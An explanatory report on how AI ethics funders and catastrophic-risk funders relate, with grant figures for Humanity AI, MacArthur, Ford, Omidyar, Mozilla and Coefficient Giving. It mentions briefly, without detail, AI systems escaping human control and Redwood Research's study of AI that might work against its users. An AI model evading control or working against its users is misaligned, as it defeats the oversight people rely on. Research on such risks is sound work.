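# Coordination between AI ethics funders and catastrophic-risk funders

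## The two groups of funders and the three ways they could relate

Private donors fund much of the research, advocacy and journalism on artificial intelligence done outside companies and governments. Most of the larger donors belong to one of two groups. Public-interest funders, also known as AI ethics funders, are foundations whose AI grants focus on rights, fairness, labor, democracy, culture and corporate accountability. Prominent examples are the MacArthur Foundation, the Ford Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Omidyar Network. Catastrophic-risk funders give mainly to prevent mass death, loss of human control over AI or comparable disasters. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Others are the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors.

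The two groups have worked on the same technology for about a decade, mostly separately. They could agree to divide the work, pay for some of it together, or keep their distance so that neither group's reputation affects the other's grantees.

### What the grants aim at, and where the labels blur

Ten foundations jointly set out the public-interest aims in November 2023. The Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* lists five areas for their grants: protecting democracy and rights, innovating in the public interest, giving workers power over how AI changes their jobs, making AI companies more transparent and accountable, and supporting international rules. The grants pay for work such as defending elections against disinformation or pressing companies over racial bias in their systems.

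Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, give the fullest account of the catastrophic-risk funders. They define the sector as the people and organizations that use private philanthropy to try to reduce extreme AI risks, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, cyberwarfare and systems that escape human control. They trace its ideas to small communities interested in human enhancement and in better reasoning, and later to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where a dollar or a career does the most good. In their account, the sector treated AI risk early on as a technical problem for experts and relied on a few rich donors, and both left it with little public support. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Open Philanthropy described its own purpose more narrowly, as reducing catastrophic risks from "transformative AI", meaning AI that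 could change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Plenty of work fits under either heading. Campos and Schiff list privacy, manipulation, misinformation, independent auditing and job losses as concerns that both communities may share. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, calls the difference between the fields "mostly one of emphasis".

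Some donors also take up both groups' concerns. When the ten foundations announced their initiative, a senior vice president of Omidyar Network wrote in *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023) of steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms". A week earlier, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, another of the ten, had been listed with Tallinn as a backer of the AI Safety Fund. The fund, of just over $10 million, was set up with four AI companies to pay for tests of dangerous abilities in the most capable models. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), Packard had not yet formally committed its money. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that now runs the fund, has since listed Packard as a supporter in *AI Safety Fund*.

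Some big donors belong in neither group. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, for instance, have put $148 million into a program that helps young scientists apply AI in their research, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023). So it seems safer to sort donors by the aim of most of their AI grants than by their beliefs, and to expect exceptions.

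### Three kinds of institution, and the limits on lobbying

How easily two donors can cooperate depends partly on what kind of institutions they are. A private foundation usually gets its money from one person, family or company. Its board sets priorities, and US law requires it to pay out roughly 5% of its assets a year. The Ford Foundation, with an endowment of about $16 billion, is a typical example.

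A donor adviser researches and recommends grants, but its clients own the money and make the decisions. Coefficient Giving works mostly with the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff explain in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that it also advises other donors, some with billions to give. An adviser can therefore join a shared grant only if a client agrees.

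In a pooled fund, several donors pay into one account and a joint body chooses the grants, so each donor gives up some control. Donors give up less control in aligned grantmaking, where each foundation keeps its own budget and makes its own grants toward priorities it has agreed on with others.

US tax law limits how funders can support changes to legislation. A private foundation faces a penalty tax if it spends money on lobbying or earmarks a grant for it. It may still pay for research, litigation and public education, and it may give unrestricted support to a charity that does some lobbying within legal limits. A "social welfare" organization, which the tax code treats separately, can lobby without those limits, but donors get no charitable deduction for supporting it. Living donors like Moskovitz, Tallinn or Pierre Omidyar, the eBay founder behind Omidyar Network, can give to such an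 organization personally, an option that endowed foundations like Ford and MacArthur don't have. If the two groups wanted the same bill passed, they could jointly fund the research behind it much more easily than the campaign for it.

### The money up to 2024

Before 2015, only a few private donors paid for work on catastrophic AI risk. In January 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, for a worldwide research program on keeping AI beneficial (Galef, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, 2015). Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the grant competition that followed (Open Philanthropy, *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*, 2017). By July 2015, 37 research groups had shared about $7 million (Fortune, 2015). The two donors co-funded this work, but both came from the catastrophic-risk side.

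The public-interest side got its first big pooled fund, the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, two years later. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) put it at $27 million. Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), in *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report*, count $26 million: $10 million each from Luminate (part of Omidyar's philanthropic group) and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, $5 million from the Knight Foundation and $1 million from the Hewlett Foundation. The $1 million difference matches the amount that the investor Jim Pallotta pledged at the launch, and the evaluation does not list him as a donor.

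According to the evaluation, the Miami Foundation handled the pool's money. A steering committee of 18 people, six of them with votes, advised on grants and hired a director, who chose projects together with the two anchor institutions, the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The pool gave about $23 million to 39 grantees. The two anchors received $14.5 million, about 62% of the total. Another $8.1 million went to organizations that the director and the anchors already knew, and only $750,000 went through an open call. Etulain and colleagues credit the initiative with helping the field grow, and a quarter of grantees linked specific policy changes to their work. But the evaluators also thought it could have done more for diversity, with 80% of the money going to academic institutions and 15% of grantees based outside the United States. The pool brought funders together but did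 much less to widen the range of organizations that received money.

Open Philanthropy started an AI program around 2016 under Holden Karnofsky, and it soon became the main grantmaker for catastrophic risk. Campos and Schiff put its total at $330 million by 2023. McAleese, in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (updated 2025), gives about $336 million, including $46 million in 2023. Since the totals are so close despite their different dates, they probably don't cover the same grants, and both are best treated as rough. McAleese also puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI giving at about $53 million since 2019.

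The growth was uneven. The Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave around $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022, and FTX went bankrupt that November. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received a single cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million, about twice the total McAleese attributes to Open Philanthropy. McAleese leaves this donation out of his chart of yearly spending. Anyone comparing the two groups' budgets has to decide whether and how to count it.

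The public-interest foundations made their largest joint announcement to that point on November 1, 2023. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) lists the ten funders: the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Democracy Fund, the Ford Foundation, the Heising-Simons Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation, Omidyar Network, Open Society Foundations and the Wallace Global Fund. Together they had committed "more than $200 million" and were forming a network to coordinate new giving. This was aligned grantmaking and a precursor to Humanity AI, a coalition that includes several of the same foundations.

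That $200 million is not really comparable with Open Philanthropy's $330 million. Neither the White House nor the foundations broke the $200 million down by donor or said what period it covered, and some of it may not have been new money, since the examples in the foundations' release are of "ongoing work".

### The quarrel of 2023

By then the two communities these donors support had publicly fallen out. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers who study the harms of existing AI objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and overlooked harm the industry was already causing. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, later issued a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction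 from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Funders divided along the same lines, at least in the best-known cases. Musk had financed the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy provided most of the Center for AI Safety's support. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, one of the pause letter's sharpest critics, had started her research institute with $3.7 million from MacArthur, Ford, the Kapor Center, Open Society and the Rockefeller Foundation, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported.

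*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects what the two communities have said about each other. It capitalizes "Ethics" and "Alignment" to mark them as stereotypes, which it describes in order to challenge them.

On evidence, Ethics complained that Alignment exaggerated what AI can do, failed to explain how AI would kill everyone, and assigned probabilities to catastrophe without any basis. Alignment answered that its critics dismissed uncontrollable AI without a sound argument, often with ridicule such as calling language models "spicy autocorrect". It added that capabilities were growing unpredictably and that nobody knew how to make an AI's goals compatible with human ones.

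Ethics critics made harsher charges about motives. They described Alignment as a closed circle of highly educated, fairly affluent white men who worry about extinction because it is the only AI harm likely to affect them. Some traced the whole agenda to eugenics. Alignment researchers called this unfair and argued that the case for preventing a catastrophe does not depend on its proponents' other opinions.

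Each community also felt mistreated. Campos and Schiff write that when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak about AI's dangers, some in AI ethics asked why he had not reacted the same way when Google pushed Gebru out two years earlier. Alignment researchers complained of being punished socially and professionally for raising their concerns in good faith.

Ethics critics said that spending on extinction risk drew funds and talent away from present harms, bought influence in Washington and helped companies recruit. Some on the Alignment side dispute that there is any such imbalance. A later section covers the studies on whether one concern displaces the other. The worry about ties to industry has some basis. Open Philanthropy once granted $30 million to OpenAI, and Campos and Schiff, who are not hostile to the sector, think the potential for conflicts of interest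 is real. They find it odd that the sector built alliances with AI companies but largely failed to build them with AI ethics groups, which seem to them more natural allies.

Häggström expected to find equal hostility on both sides, but concluded that calls for the other camp to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists. He is open about leaning toward safety, and his evidence is a reading of the literature. Being told to be quiet is also only one kind of slight. Bristow and colleagues report that the safety camp dismissed some ethics researchers' expertise and called their subjects "pet issues."

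Bristow and colleagues see a real disagreement between the two camps over how likely AI is to escape control, and a real difference in values between protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and attending first to those who are worst off now. But they reject the idea that everyone fits one camp or the other. People disagree about how soon AI will do most paid work, whether openly released models are dangerous, and whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, and someone's opinion on one of these questions does not determine their opinion on the others. Security specialists, open-source developers, regulators and people in poorer countries often fit neither camp. Both camps also worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, and they support many of the same policies.

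The paper is a synthesis with no survey behind it, and it leaves out some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check every charge or tell how many people hold each view. Still, if its picture is even roughly right, a foundation that wants to work with both sides should be able to find grantees who do not regard the other side as an enemy.

### Dividing, sharing or separating

In a division of labor, donors agree, openly or tacitly, to cover different work. This would be the best arrangement only if the two kinds of work needed different expertise and contacts, so that MacArthur picked better labor projects than Coefficient Giving would, and Coefficient Giving picked better technical ones. The two sides together would also have to cover nearly all the important work. Each would need to trust the other to keep funding its part, since a tacit division can end without anyone announcing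 it.

Co-funding means that two or more donors pay for the same organization or project, through a pooled fund or separate grants. It makes sense when both groups value a piece of work but neither will pay enough for it alone, or when having a mix of donors protects the grantee, because no single donor can dictate to it or force it to close by leaving. However, deciding jointly takes extra effort, and donors may settle on whatever offends nobody. The value of co-funding also depends largely on fungibility, the degree to which one donor's dollar can replace another's without changing what the recipient does or how outsiders see it. If dollars are fully interchangeable, a second donor may merely free the first to spend elsewhere.

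Separation means avoiding shared grants and visible ties. The case for it holds only if association with a funder would hurt the grantee's reputation among the people it needs to persuade more than the money would help, and if staying apart would prevent that harm. If critics link the two groups anyway, the grantee loses the money and gains nothing. Separation is different from a division of labor, because donors can divide the work and still appear together in public, or avoid each other and fund the same thing twice.

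Häggström describes two ways neighboring fields can affect each other. If they draw on a fixed pool of money and attention, whatever one gains the other loses, and cooperation is mostly bargaining over shares. If interest in one makes people care more about the whole subject, both can gain, and joint work looks more attractive. Which case applies may well differ from one kind of grant to another, so funders don't need to choose a single arrangement for all of them.

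No single kind of evidence can settle the choice. Grant records show who paid whom, how much and when, but seldom why, and never what would have happened otherwise. They are also incomplete. The *AI safety funder bulletin* used Coefficient Giving's public grants without a total for the unpublished ones, and McAleese's chart leaves out most individual donors and the companies' own spending. Theory can show what follows from assumptions about donors' goals, but not whether those assumptions hold for real donors. Experiments and surveys can test how the public or researchers react to each concern, but this is only indirect evidence of how a foundation's board reacts. Past campaigns and scandals provide the most direct evidence about the decision, but people tend to remember the dramatic ones.

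## What MacArthur, Ford, Omidyar and Mozilla pay for

MacArthur, Ford, Omidyar Network and Mozilla each make their own AI grants. Since October 2025 they have also belonged to Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that has pledged $500 million over five years. MacArthur has announced aims, recipients and amounts for a good part of its AI work, while Omidyar's and Mozilla's aims are much easier to find than the amounts they give.

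### MacArthur's two programs

MacArthur has about $9 billion in assets and two programs that address AI. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest*, the program of that name aims to strengthen democratic oversight of AI through evaluations, audits and other ways of holding developers and users to account. An audit here is roughly a check on how a system affects people, such as patients or loan applicants. The program supports researchers who develop these checks, organizations that work on AI laws and their enforcement, and networks of professionals who use AI in fields like healthcare and education. Where possible, the program gives general operating support, which grantees can spend as they choose.

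The program is also exploring two newer areas, linguistic diversity in AI and the overlap of AI with national security and geopolitics. One reason MacArthur gives for its work is that a race for "AI dominance" among a few companies and governments is eroding efforts to keep AI accurate, safe and respectful of human rights. Catastrophic-risk funders worry about the same race, but mostly because it could end in catastrophe.

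AI Opportunity is newer and more hopeful in tone. Its purpose, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *AI Opportunity*, is to expand who creates, uses and benefits from AI. It will focus on AI for communities and nonprofits, and on the economy and workforce, particularly young people in Chicago. MacArthur was hiring a director when Humanity AI launched and was still looking in early 2026, when it described its grantmaking strategy as at an early stage. It is too soon to say what a typical grant looks like.

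AI Opportunity is one of MacArthur's "Big Bets", large programs with a scheduled end. MacArthur's *New Work* lists an earlier Big Bet, Nuclear Challenges, which closed in 2023. MacArthur has therefore funded work on a catastrophic risk before, but AI Opportunity's stated aims don't continue that work.

The best evidence of what MacArthur actually buys is a set of aligned grants that support Humanity AI's priorities. The MacArthur Foundation announced $10 million of them after the coalition's launch:

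| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | $2 million | Expand its work on national security and AI |
| Brookings Institution | $2 million | Help decision-makers understand AI's effects and write policy |
| London School of Economics | $2 million | Run a global forum on AI and social science |
| New America | $1 million | Start an international dialogue on shared AI challenges, with related work on geopolitics |
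| Pulitzer Center | $1 million | Expand a network of journalists who report on AI's effects |
| Washington Center for Equitable Growth | $1 million | Improve research on measuring AI's effect on the economy and jobs |
| Data & Society Research Institute | $500,000 | Deepen work on civic engagement and public conversation about AI |
| Human Rights Data Analysis Group | $500,000 | Develop AI infrastructure for civil society |

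Three think tanks and a university receive $6 million of the $10 million. None of the grants' stated purposes mentions loss of control over AI or weapons that could kill large numbers of people. The grants to New America and to AI Now, a policy group that wants AI companies to answer to the public, come closest, but MacArthur describes them too briefly to tell whether either will cover catastrophic risks.

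### Ford, Omidyar and Mozilla

Ford's work on AI belongs to its Technology and Society program. In the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, the program's director, Lori McGlinchey, argues for building fundamental rights into the technology that affects people's lives. This fits Ford's wider mission of reducing inequality.

One Ford grantee is the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics, journalists and civil society groups. The Ford Foundation's *Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society* lists $550,000 for a program on openness and transparency. Ford approved $400,000 in August 2023 and another $150,000 in July 2025, when the grant ended. The Partnership and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru started with help from Ford and others, have since received money from Humanity AI's pooled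 fund. Ford files the Partnership on AI grant under "Technology", a much wider category than AI, so anyone who wanted Ford's AI total would have to sort the grants by hand.

Omidyar Network wants to steer the digital revolution toward "shared power, prosperity, and possibility". *Omidyar Network Fund Inc*, a profile by the foundation-data company Kindora, describes recent grants for worker power, journalism, civic infrastructure and AI governance. Its examples include the Aspen Institute's Aspen Digital project and a World Bank trust fund for identification systems. Omidyar also makes program-related investments, which are loans or equity stakes that serve a charitable purpose, so its grants alone may understate its funding for the field.

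In an interview for Fast Company's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*, Michele Jawando, Omidyar's president when Humanity AI launched, described one project the coalition wanted to support. It would protect the intellectual property of creative workers and give people such as actors tools to control their own image. Jawando also argued that companies should want the benefits of AI to spread widely, because people who feel shut out of an industrial revolution eventually react against it.

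The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit parent of the company that makes the Firefox browser, puts the most weight on openness. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) quotes its executive director, Nabiha Syed, calling for systems that are "open by design". The grant-search service Granted mentions $1 million from Mozilla for democratic AI tools, but only in passing and without naming a recipient. Few other amounts are available, so Mozilla's AI budget can't be estimated from these sources.

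### How Humanity AI works

Humanity AI launched on October 14, 2025. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) names Omidyar and MacArthur as co-chairs. The other founding members are Ford, Mozilla, the Doris Duke Foundation, the Kapor Foundation, the Lumina Foundation, the Mellon Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Siegel Family Endowment.

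Six of these ten had also joined the $200 million pledge of 2023. The four newcomers are Doris Duke and Mellon, which support the arts and humanities; Lumina, which works on higher education; and Siegel, which is interested in learning, jobs and infrastructure. As the membership changed, education and culture were given their own headings in the list of priorities, and the 2023 aim of supporting international rules for AI no longer had one.

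The coalition has five issue areas:

- Democracy covers rights and freedoms, transparency in the use of AI, and access to trustworthy information.
- Education means shaping classroom AI around students' interests.
- Humanities and culture is largely about protecting artists' work from theft and strengthening their ownership of it.
- Labor and economy is about using AI to help workers instead of replacing them.
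- Security has a less settled meaning, which matters a good deal for any cooperation with catastrophic-risk funders.

A member only has to make grants in one of the five areas, so Mellon does not have to fund anything on security, and Lumina does not have to fund the arts.

Some of the money goes out as aligned grants, on which the other members give input, according to Fast Company. The rest goes through a pooled fund held by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors (RPA), a nonprofit that manages giving for other donors. RPA is the fund's fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor takes in the money and handles the legal and administrative work for a project that is not itself a charity.

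Several members were already used to pooling money through RPA. Omidyar, MacArthur and Packard have all supported the Trust for Civic Infrastructure, another RPA project in which donors fund civic groups together. Packard's grants database lists 30 grants to RPA since 2023, worth $41.7 million, for joint efforts on subjects from oceans to reproductive health. Joining another RPA fund was easy for these foundations. A catastrophic-risk funder would join without those habits and relationships.

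Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026) announced Goldberg as Humanity AI's first executive director on July 29, 2026, eleven weeks after the first pooled grants. She had spent eight years leading research and development at Jigsaw, a unit of Google that builds free technology for public purposes. Humanity AI also has an advisory board, which Siegel joined. An outside donor would want to know who votes on pooled grants and whether donors who give more have more say, but the launch announcements don't cover either.

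The published terms don't exclude catastrophic-risk funders. The founders invited others to join, and a donor that funded research on AI and elections, for example, would meet the one stated condition. But the MacArthur Foundation said it hoped to add voices on AI's "social and cultural impact", and Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn would not usually describe their interests that way.

Humanity AI's members don't expect to match the industry's spending. Fast Company noted that their $500 million is a quarter of startup Thinking Machines Lab's first funding round. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said that even the foundation's entire endowment would come nowhere near what technology companies and their investors are spending. The case for Humanity AI therefore depends on coordination. Its ten donors share what they learn, and Palfrey hopes they will achieve more together than they could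 separately.

### How much is pooled, and how much is new

Humanity AI has not published how much of the $500 million is in the pool, how much each member pledged, or how much would have gone to AI anyway. There are some clues about the pool:

- The Packard Foundation's *Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors* lists $2.3 million for Humanity AI, spread over 60 months.
- The Siegel Family Endowment committed $1 million and said it would keep making its own aligned grants on top of that.
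- Kindora's *Chicago Commitment*, which reproduces entries from MacArthur's 2025 tax filing, shows $10 million to RPA for "the governance of artificial intelligence in the public interest".

The MacArthur entry doesn't name Humanity AI, but the recipient, year and purpose all fit, so the payment is probably MacArthur's share of the pool. It is separate from the foundation's $10 million of aligned grants, which went directly to the eight organizations in the table above.

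If that reading is correct, three members have put in $13.3 million between them. The pool has announced a little over $18 million in grants, so at least another $4.7 million must come from the other seven members or from later payments. If all ten members gave as much on average as these three, the pool would hold about $44 million, or 9% of the pledge. This estimate is rough because it relies on only three donors, and one large contribution from Ford or Mellon would change it. Still, the known contributions are far below the average of $50 million per member needed to pool the full $500 million. Individual foundations will probably decide where most of the money goes.

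Siegel's vice president, Joshua Elder, said the coalition lets foundations learn from each other while "maintaining our individual grantmaking strategies". Siegel's own recent grants for technology in the public interest total more than $10 million, at least ten times its commitment to Humanity AI.

It is harder to tell whether the money is new, partly because "new" can mean either that a foundation has just awarded a grant or that AI work as a whole ends up with more money than it otherwise would have. MacArthur refers to more than $500 million in "new investments" without saying which it means. But it also says that grants from its Technology in the Public Interest program contribute to its commitments to Humanity AI and to another partnership, Current AI, so at least part of its pledge consists of a standing program's regular work. The same grant might even count toward both commitments,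 though MacArthur has not said that any does.

Some of the money may well be additional. AI Opportunity is a new program, and the MacArthur Foundation's *Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028* (2026) announced a rise in its overall giving, though not one reserved for AI. Outsiders can't calculate the increase because they have no figure for what the ten members spent on AI before October 2025. A catastrophic-risk funder deciding whether labor or accountability work still needs its money would want to know if those fields are about to gain $100 million a year or mostly keep what they had.

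About $28 million has been publicly announced so far, with $18 million from the pool and the rest from MacArthur's aligned grants. That is 5.6% of the pledge, nearly 14 months into a 60-month program. The true figure is surely higher, since other members have presumably made grants they did not announce under the Humanity AI name.

### The first grants from the pool

The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) dates the pool's first round to May 12, 2026. The $18 million includes $8 million already awarded and $10 million set aside for an open call. The awards are 1.6% of the pledge, and the full $18 million is 3.6%.

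Ten organizations received $500,000 each. Half of them work mainly on rights, harms or the accountability of technology companies:

- AI Now studies AI's effects on labor, climate and government.
- The Center for Democracy and Technology works with legislators and regulators on civil liberties.
- The Center on Resilience & Digital Justice seeks accountability and repair for digital harms.
- TechEquity presses the technology industry to spread prosperity more widely.
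- DAIR supports researchers who work with the communities that AI affects.

The other five grantees do varied work. The Pulitzer Center trains and equips journalists who cover AI, and Student Defense will write guidance for colleges that are adopting it, especially those with few resources. Kinfolk Tech uses art and technology to change how people remember the past. The Partnership on AI received its grant for bringing together industry and its critics, and the Council on Foreign Relations received one to analyze AI policy issues facing the United States and the world.

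The remaining $3 million goes to AI Civics, a project on how communities can have a say in the creation and use of AI. The research institute Data & Society leads it, and the first phase will bring people together in libraries through the Digital Public Library of America. The Ford Foundation counts 12 grantees, probably these two organizations plus the other ten.

The Council on Foreign Relations and Kinfolk Tech probably did not need exactly the same amount. Ten donors can easily agree on equal grants without arguing over who deserves more, but equal grants also suggest that the donors did not try very hard to work out where an extra dollar would do the most good. The split may be even simply because the members put together this first round before the fund had a director.

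At least six of the 12 recipients were also familiar to the members. AI Now, the Pulitzer Center and Data & Society appear among MacArthur's aligned grants, Siegel has funded the Center for Democracy and Technology, and Ford has funded the Partnership on AI and DAIR. The 2017 Ethics and Governance of AI Fund also tended to support organizations its leaders knew. Donors have good reason to back groups whose work they have seen, but doing so raises the problem of fungibility within the coalition. If MacArthur would have given AI Now $2.5 million on its own, then $2 million from MacArthur and $500,000 from the pool changes little.

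The coalition also planned funding beyond the pool. When the coalition launched, Fast Company named three intended grantees: AI Now, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which defends data privacy, and the Berkeley Labor Center, which measures AI's effects on workers and trains union organizers. Only AI Now was in the first pooled round, though the other two may receive money from individual members.

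### What "security" means, and what the open call leaves out

Humanity AI's five areas include security, which the MacArthur Foundation illustrated with driverless cars and automated decisions about credit and lending. Although security sounds like the area closest to the concerns of catastrophic-risk funders, the harms in these examples are crashes and unfair loan refusals. Such harms can affect many people, but they mostly happen one at a time, and courts, insurers and regulators have ways of dealing with them. Catastrophic-risk funders worry about scenarios such as an engineered pandemic, which might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

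On the same day, Omidyar Network described the same priority differently, as finding and addressing AI security risks in critical sectors such as climate and energy. This wording is closer to catastrophic risk, because an AI-assisted attack on a power grid could be a disaster. The Associated Press, in the article that The Chronicle of Philanthropy carried, summarized the priority as defending "personal security". MacArthur also mentions public worry about AI and national security, but in the introduction to its announcement, not in its definition of the priority.

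These wordings are loose enough that a member could probably fund work on AI and biological weapons and call it security. No announced grant shows whether that is so. The $2 million to AI Now for national security comes closest, but MacArthur decided on that grant itself, not through the pool.

Humanity AI (2026) announced its open call on September 10, with applications due by October 21. Proposals had to concern education, labor and the economy, or the humanities, arts and culture. Democracy and security, the two areas most likely to interest both groups of funders, were not eligible.

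Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* accepts an unusually wide range of applicants within the three permitted areas. The coalition is seeking work in the United States that is "community-led", meaning that the people most affected by a technology set the goals and run the project. It especially wants applicants who have never thought of themselves as having a role in shaping AI. The call describes three approaches. Communities can help write the rules for AI, as when teachers meet to agree on guidelines for their schools. They can build AI, datasets or audits to suit their own needs. Or they can oppose uses of AI that they don't want, such as surveillance at work.

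Grants run from $75,000 to $1 million and last up to three years, so $10 million could fund between ten and 133 projects. The call excludes projects that mainly teach people to use AI tools, promote particular tools, or do research without leading to community action. The last exclusion would rule out much of what these foundations fund elsewhere. For example, MacArthur's $2 million for an academic forum at the London School of Economics would be a poor fit.

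A technical safety laboratory would also have little chance of funding. The call covers evaluations of how AI systems serve overlooked communities, but a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon would fall outside all three subjects. The coalition also prioritizes projects that use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, over projects that use closed models. This preference suits Mozilla's outlook and is meant to give communities more control. Many people concerned with catastrophic risk would hesitate over it, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once it has spread.

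The open call is a change from 2017. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund awarded only about 3% of its grant money through an open competition, whereas Humanity AI has assigned more than half of its first $18 million to one. It is not yet clear whether this money will reach new organizations, because Humanity AI does not appear to have announced any awards by early December 2026, about six weeks after the deadline.

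### Current AI and the European AI & Society Fund

MacArthur's other large partnership, Current AI, launched at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI* puts the initial investment at $400 million, which is 16% of the five-year target of $2.5 billion. MacArthur doesn't say how much of the $400 million it contributed. The whole sum shouldn't be added to the foundations' AI budgets, because the partners also include governments and technology companies.

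The partnership aims to build AI that serves the public, for example by opening up useful local datasets in healthcare and the media. Much of Humanity AI's money, by contrast, pays for people who study, report on or contest the AI that companies build.

Current AI's total spending does not seem to be public. According to Granted, a commercial listing, Current AI's website gives no grant sizes, eligibility rules or deadlines, and the organization has so far distributed much of its money through partnerships and direct contact instead of competitions. The listing is weak evidence, but if it is right, outsiders will have trouble telling whether Current AI has already paid for something they are considering funding.

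Some of the same foundations have supported another pooled fund, the European AI & Society Fund, which is far smaller and much easier to track. Its *Grantee Database* lists nine two-year grants from January 2026, ranging from €80,000 to €200,000. They total about €1.14 million, less than half of what Humanity AI gave to AI Civics alone.

Seven of the nine grant descriptions mention the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The largest grant, €200,000, pays the Irish Council for Civil Liberties to press for strong enforcement and to work with regulators. European Digital Rights receives €120,000 to monitor how member states apply the law and to bring complaints and lawsuits. ANEC, which represents consumers in the bodies that write technical standards, receives €118,800 to help draft AI standards. Other grants have less to do with the Act. Foxglove, a legal campaign group, receives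 €160,000 for work that includes backing more than 900 Amazon workers in a union-busting case and challenging Google over its use of news content.

The fund pays for the slow work after a law passes, when companies are still lobbying over the details and most campaigners have turned to other issues. Some of this work overlaps with the concerns of catastrophic-risk funders more than readers might guess from the grantees' names. The Ada Lovelace Institute, for example, has €80,000 to present the public's concerns to EU institutions, including the AI Office. That office also enforces the Act's rules on severe risks from the most capable models, so catastrophic-risk groups have an obvious reason to try to influence it too.

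## What catastrophic-risk funders pay for

Coefficient Giving supplies most of the money for work on catastrophic AI risk. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, which the grantmaking platform Manifund updates regularly, lists amounts for 2025 that add up to about $566 million, including $409 million from Coefficient. The rest came from much smaller donors, some of which choose their grants quite differently.

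### Coefficient Giving

The $409 million is the total of grants from two public funds. The larger, Navigating Transformative AI, made 189 grants worth $324.3 million. The second made 43 grants worth $85 million, and some of that money had little to do with AI. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes the second fund as supporting work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, such as academic fellowships, career support and strengthening the effective altruism movement.

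The public list also leaves out some grants. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million in 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people and supporting the places where they work), up from $168 million in 2024. That is more than the list shows for the whole Navigating Transformative AI fund. The $351 million is probably the better figure for AI alone, but it may be too low because the description doesn't mention policy work.

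Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion to the same kinds of AI work in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. The bulletin describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general, but Coefficient counts its biosecurity grants separately, at more than $150 million by September. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced a separate $1 billion commitment from Coefficient to global health.

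These plans can change quickly. In March 2026, Alexander Berger warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating organizations that would need large sums only later. Six months later, the AI budget was on track to reach nearly three times its 2025 level. Coefficient said this was mainly because very powerful AI might arrive sooner than it had thought, and because it expected new donors to enter the field and wanted organizations to be ready for them.

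Staff find most grants through their own research, although some programs take applications. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, got $10 million to start an institute encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety. His grant was approved 12 days after the first conversation. Humanity AI made its first pooled grants about seven months after its launch, though ten foundations had a say in those.

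The largest grants are now far bigger than anything Humanity AI has announced:

- Resolution, a new organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, has $160 million for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.
- Redwood Research has more than $70 million over two years. It studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their users.
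- Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, has $68 million over three years.

Resolution's grant alone equals almost a third of Humanity AI's five-year pledge. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is the base and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder so far, so Resolution would have no other source of funding if Coefficient changed its mind.

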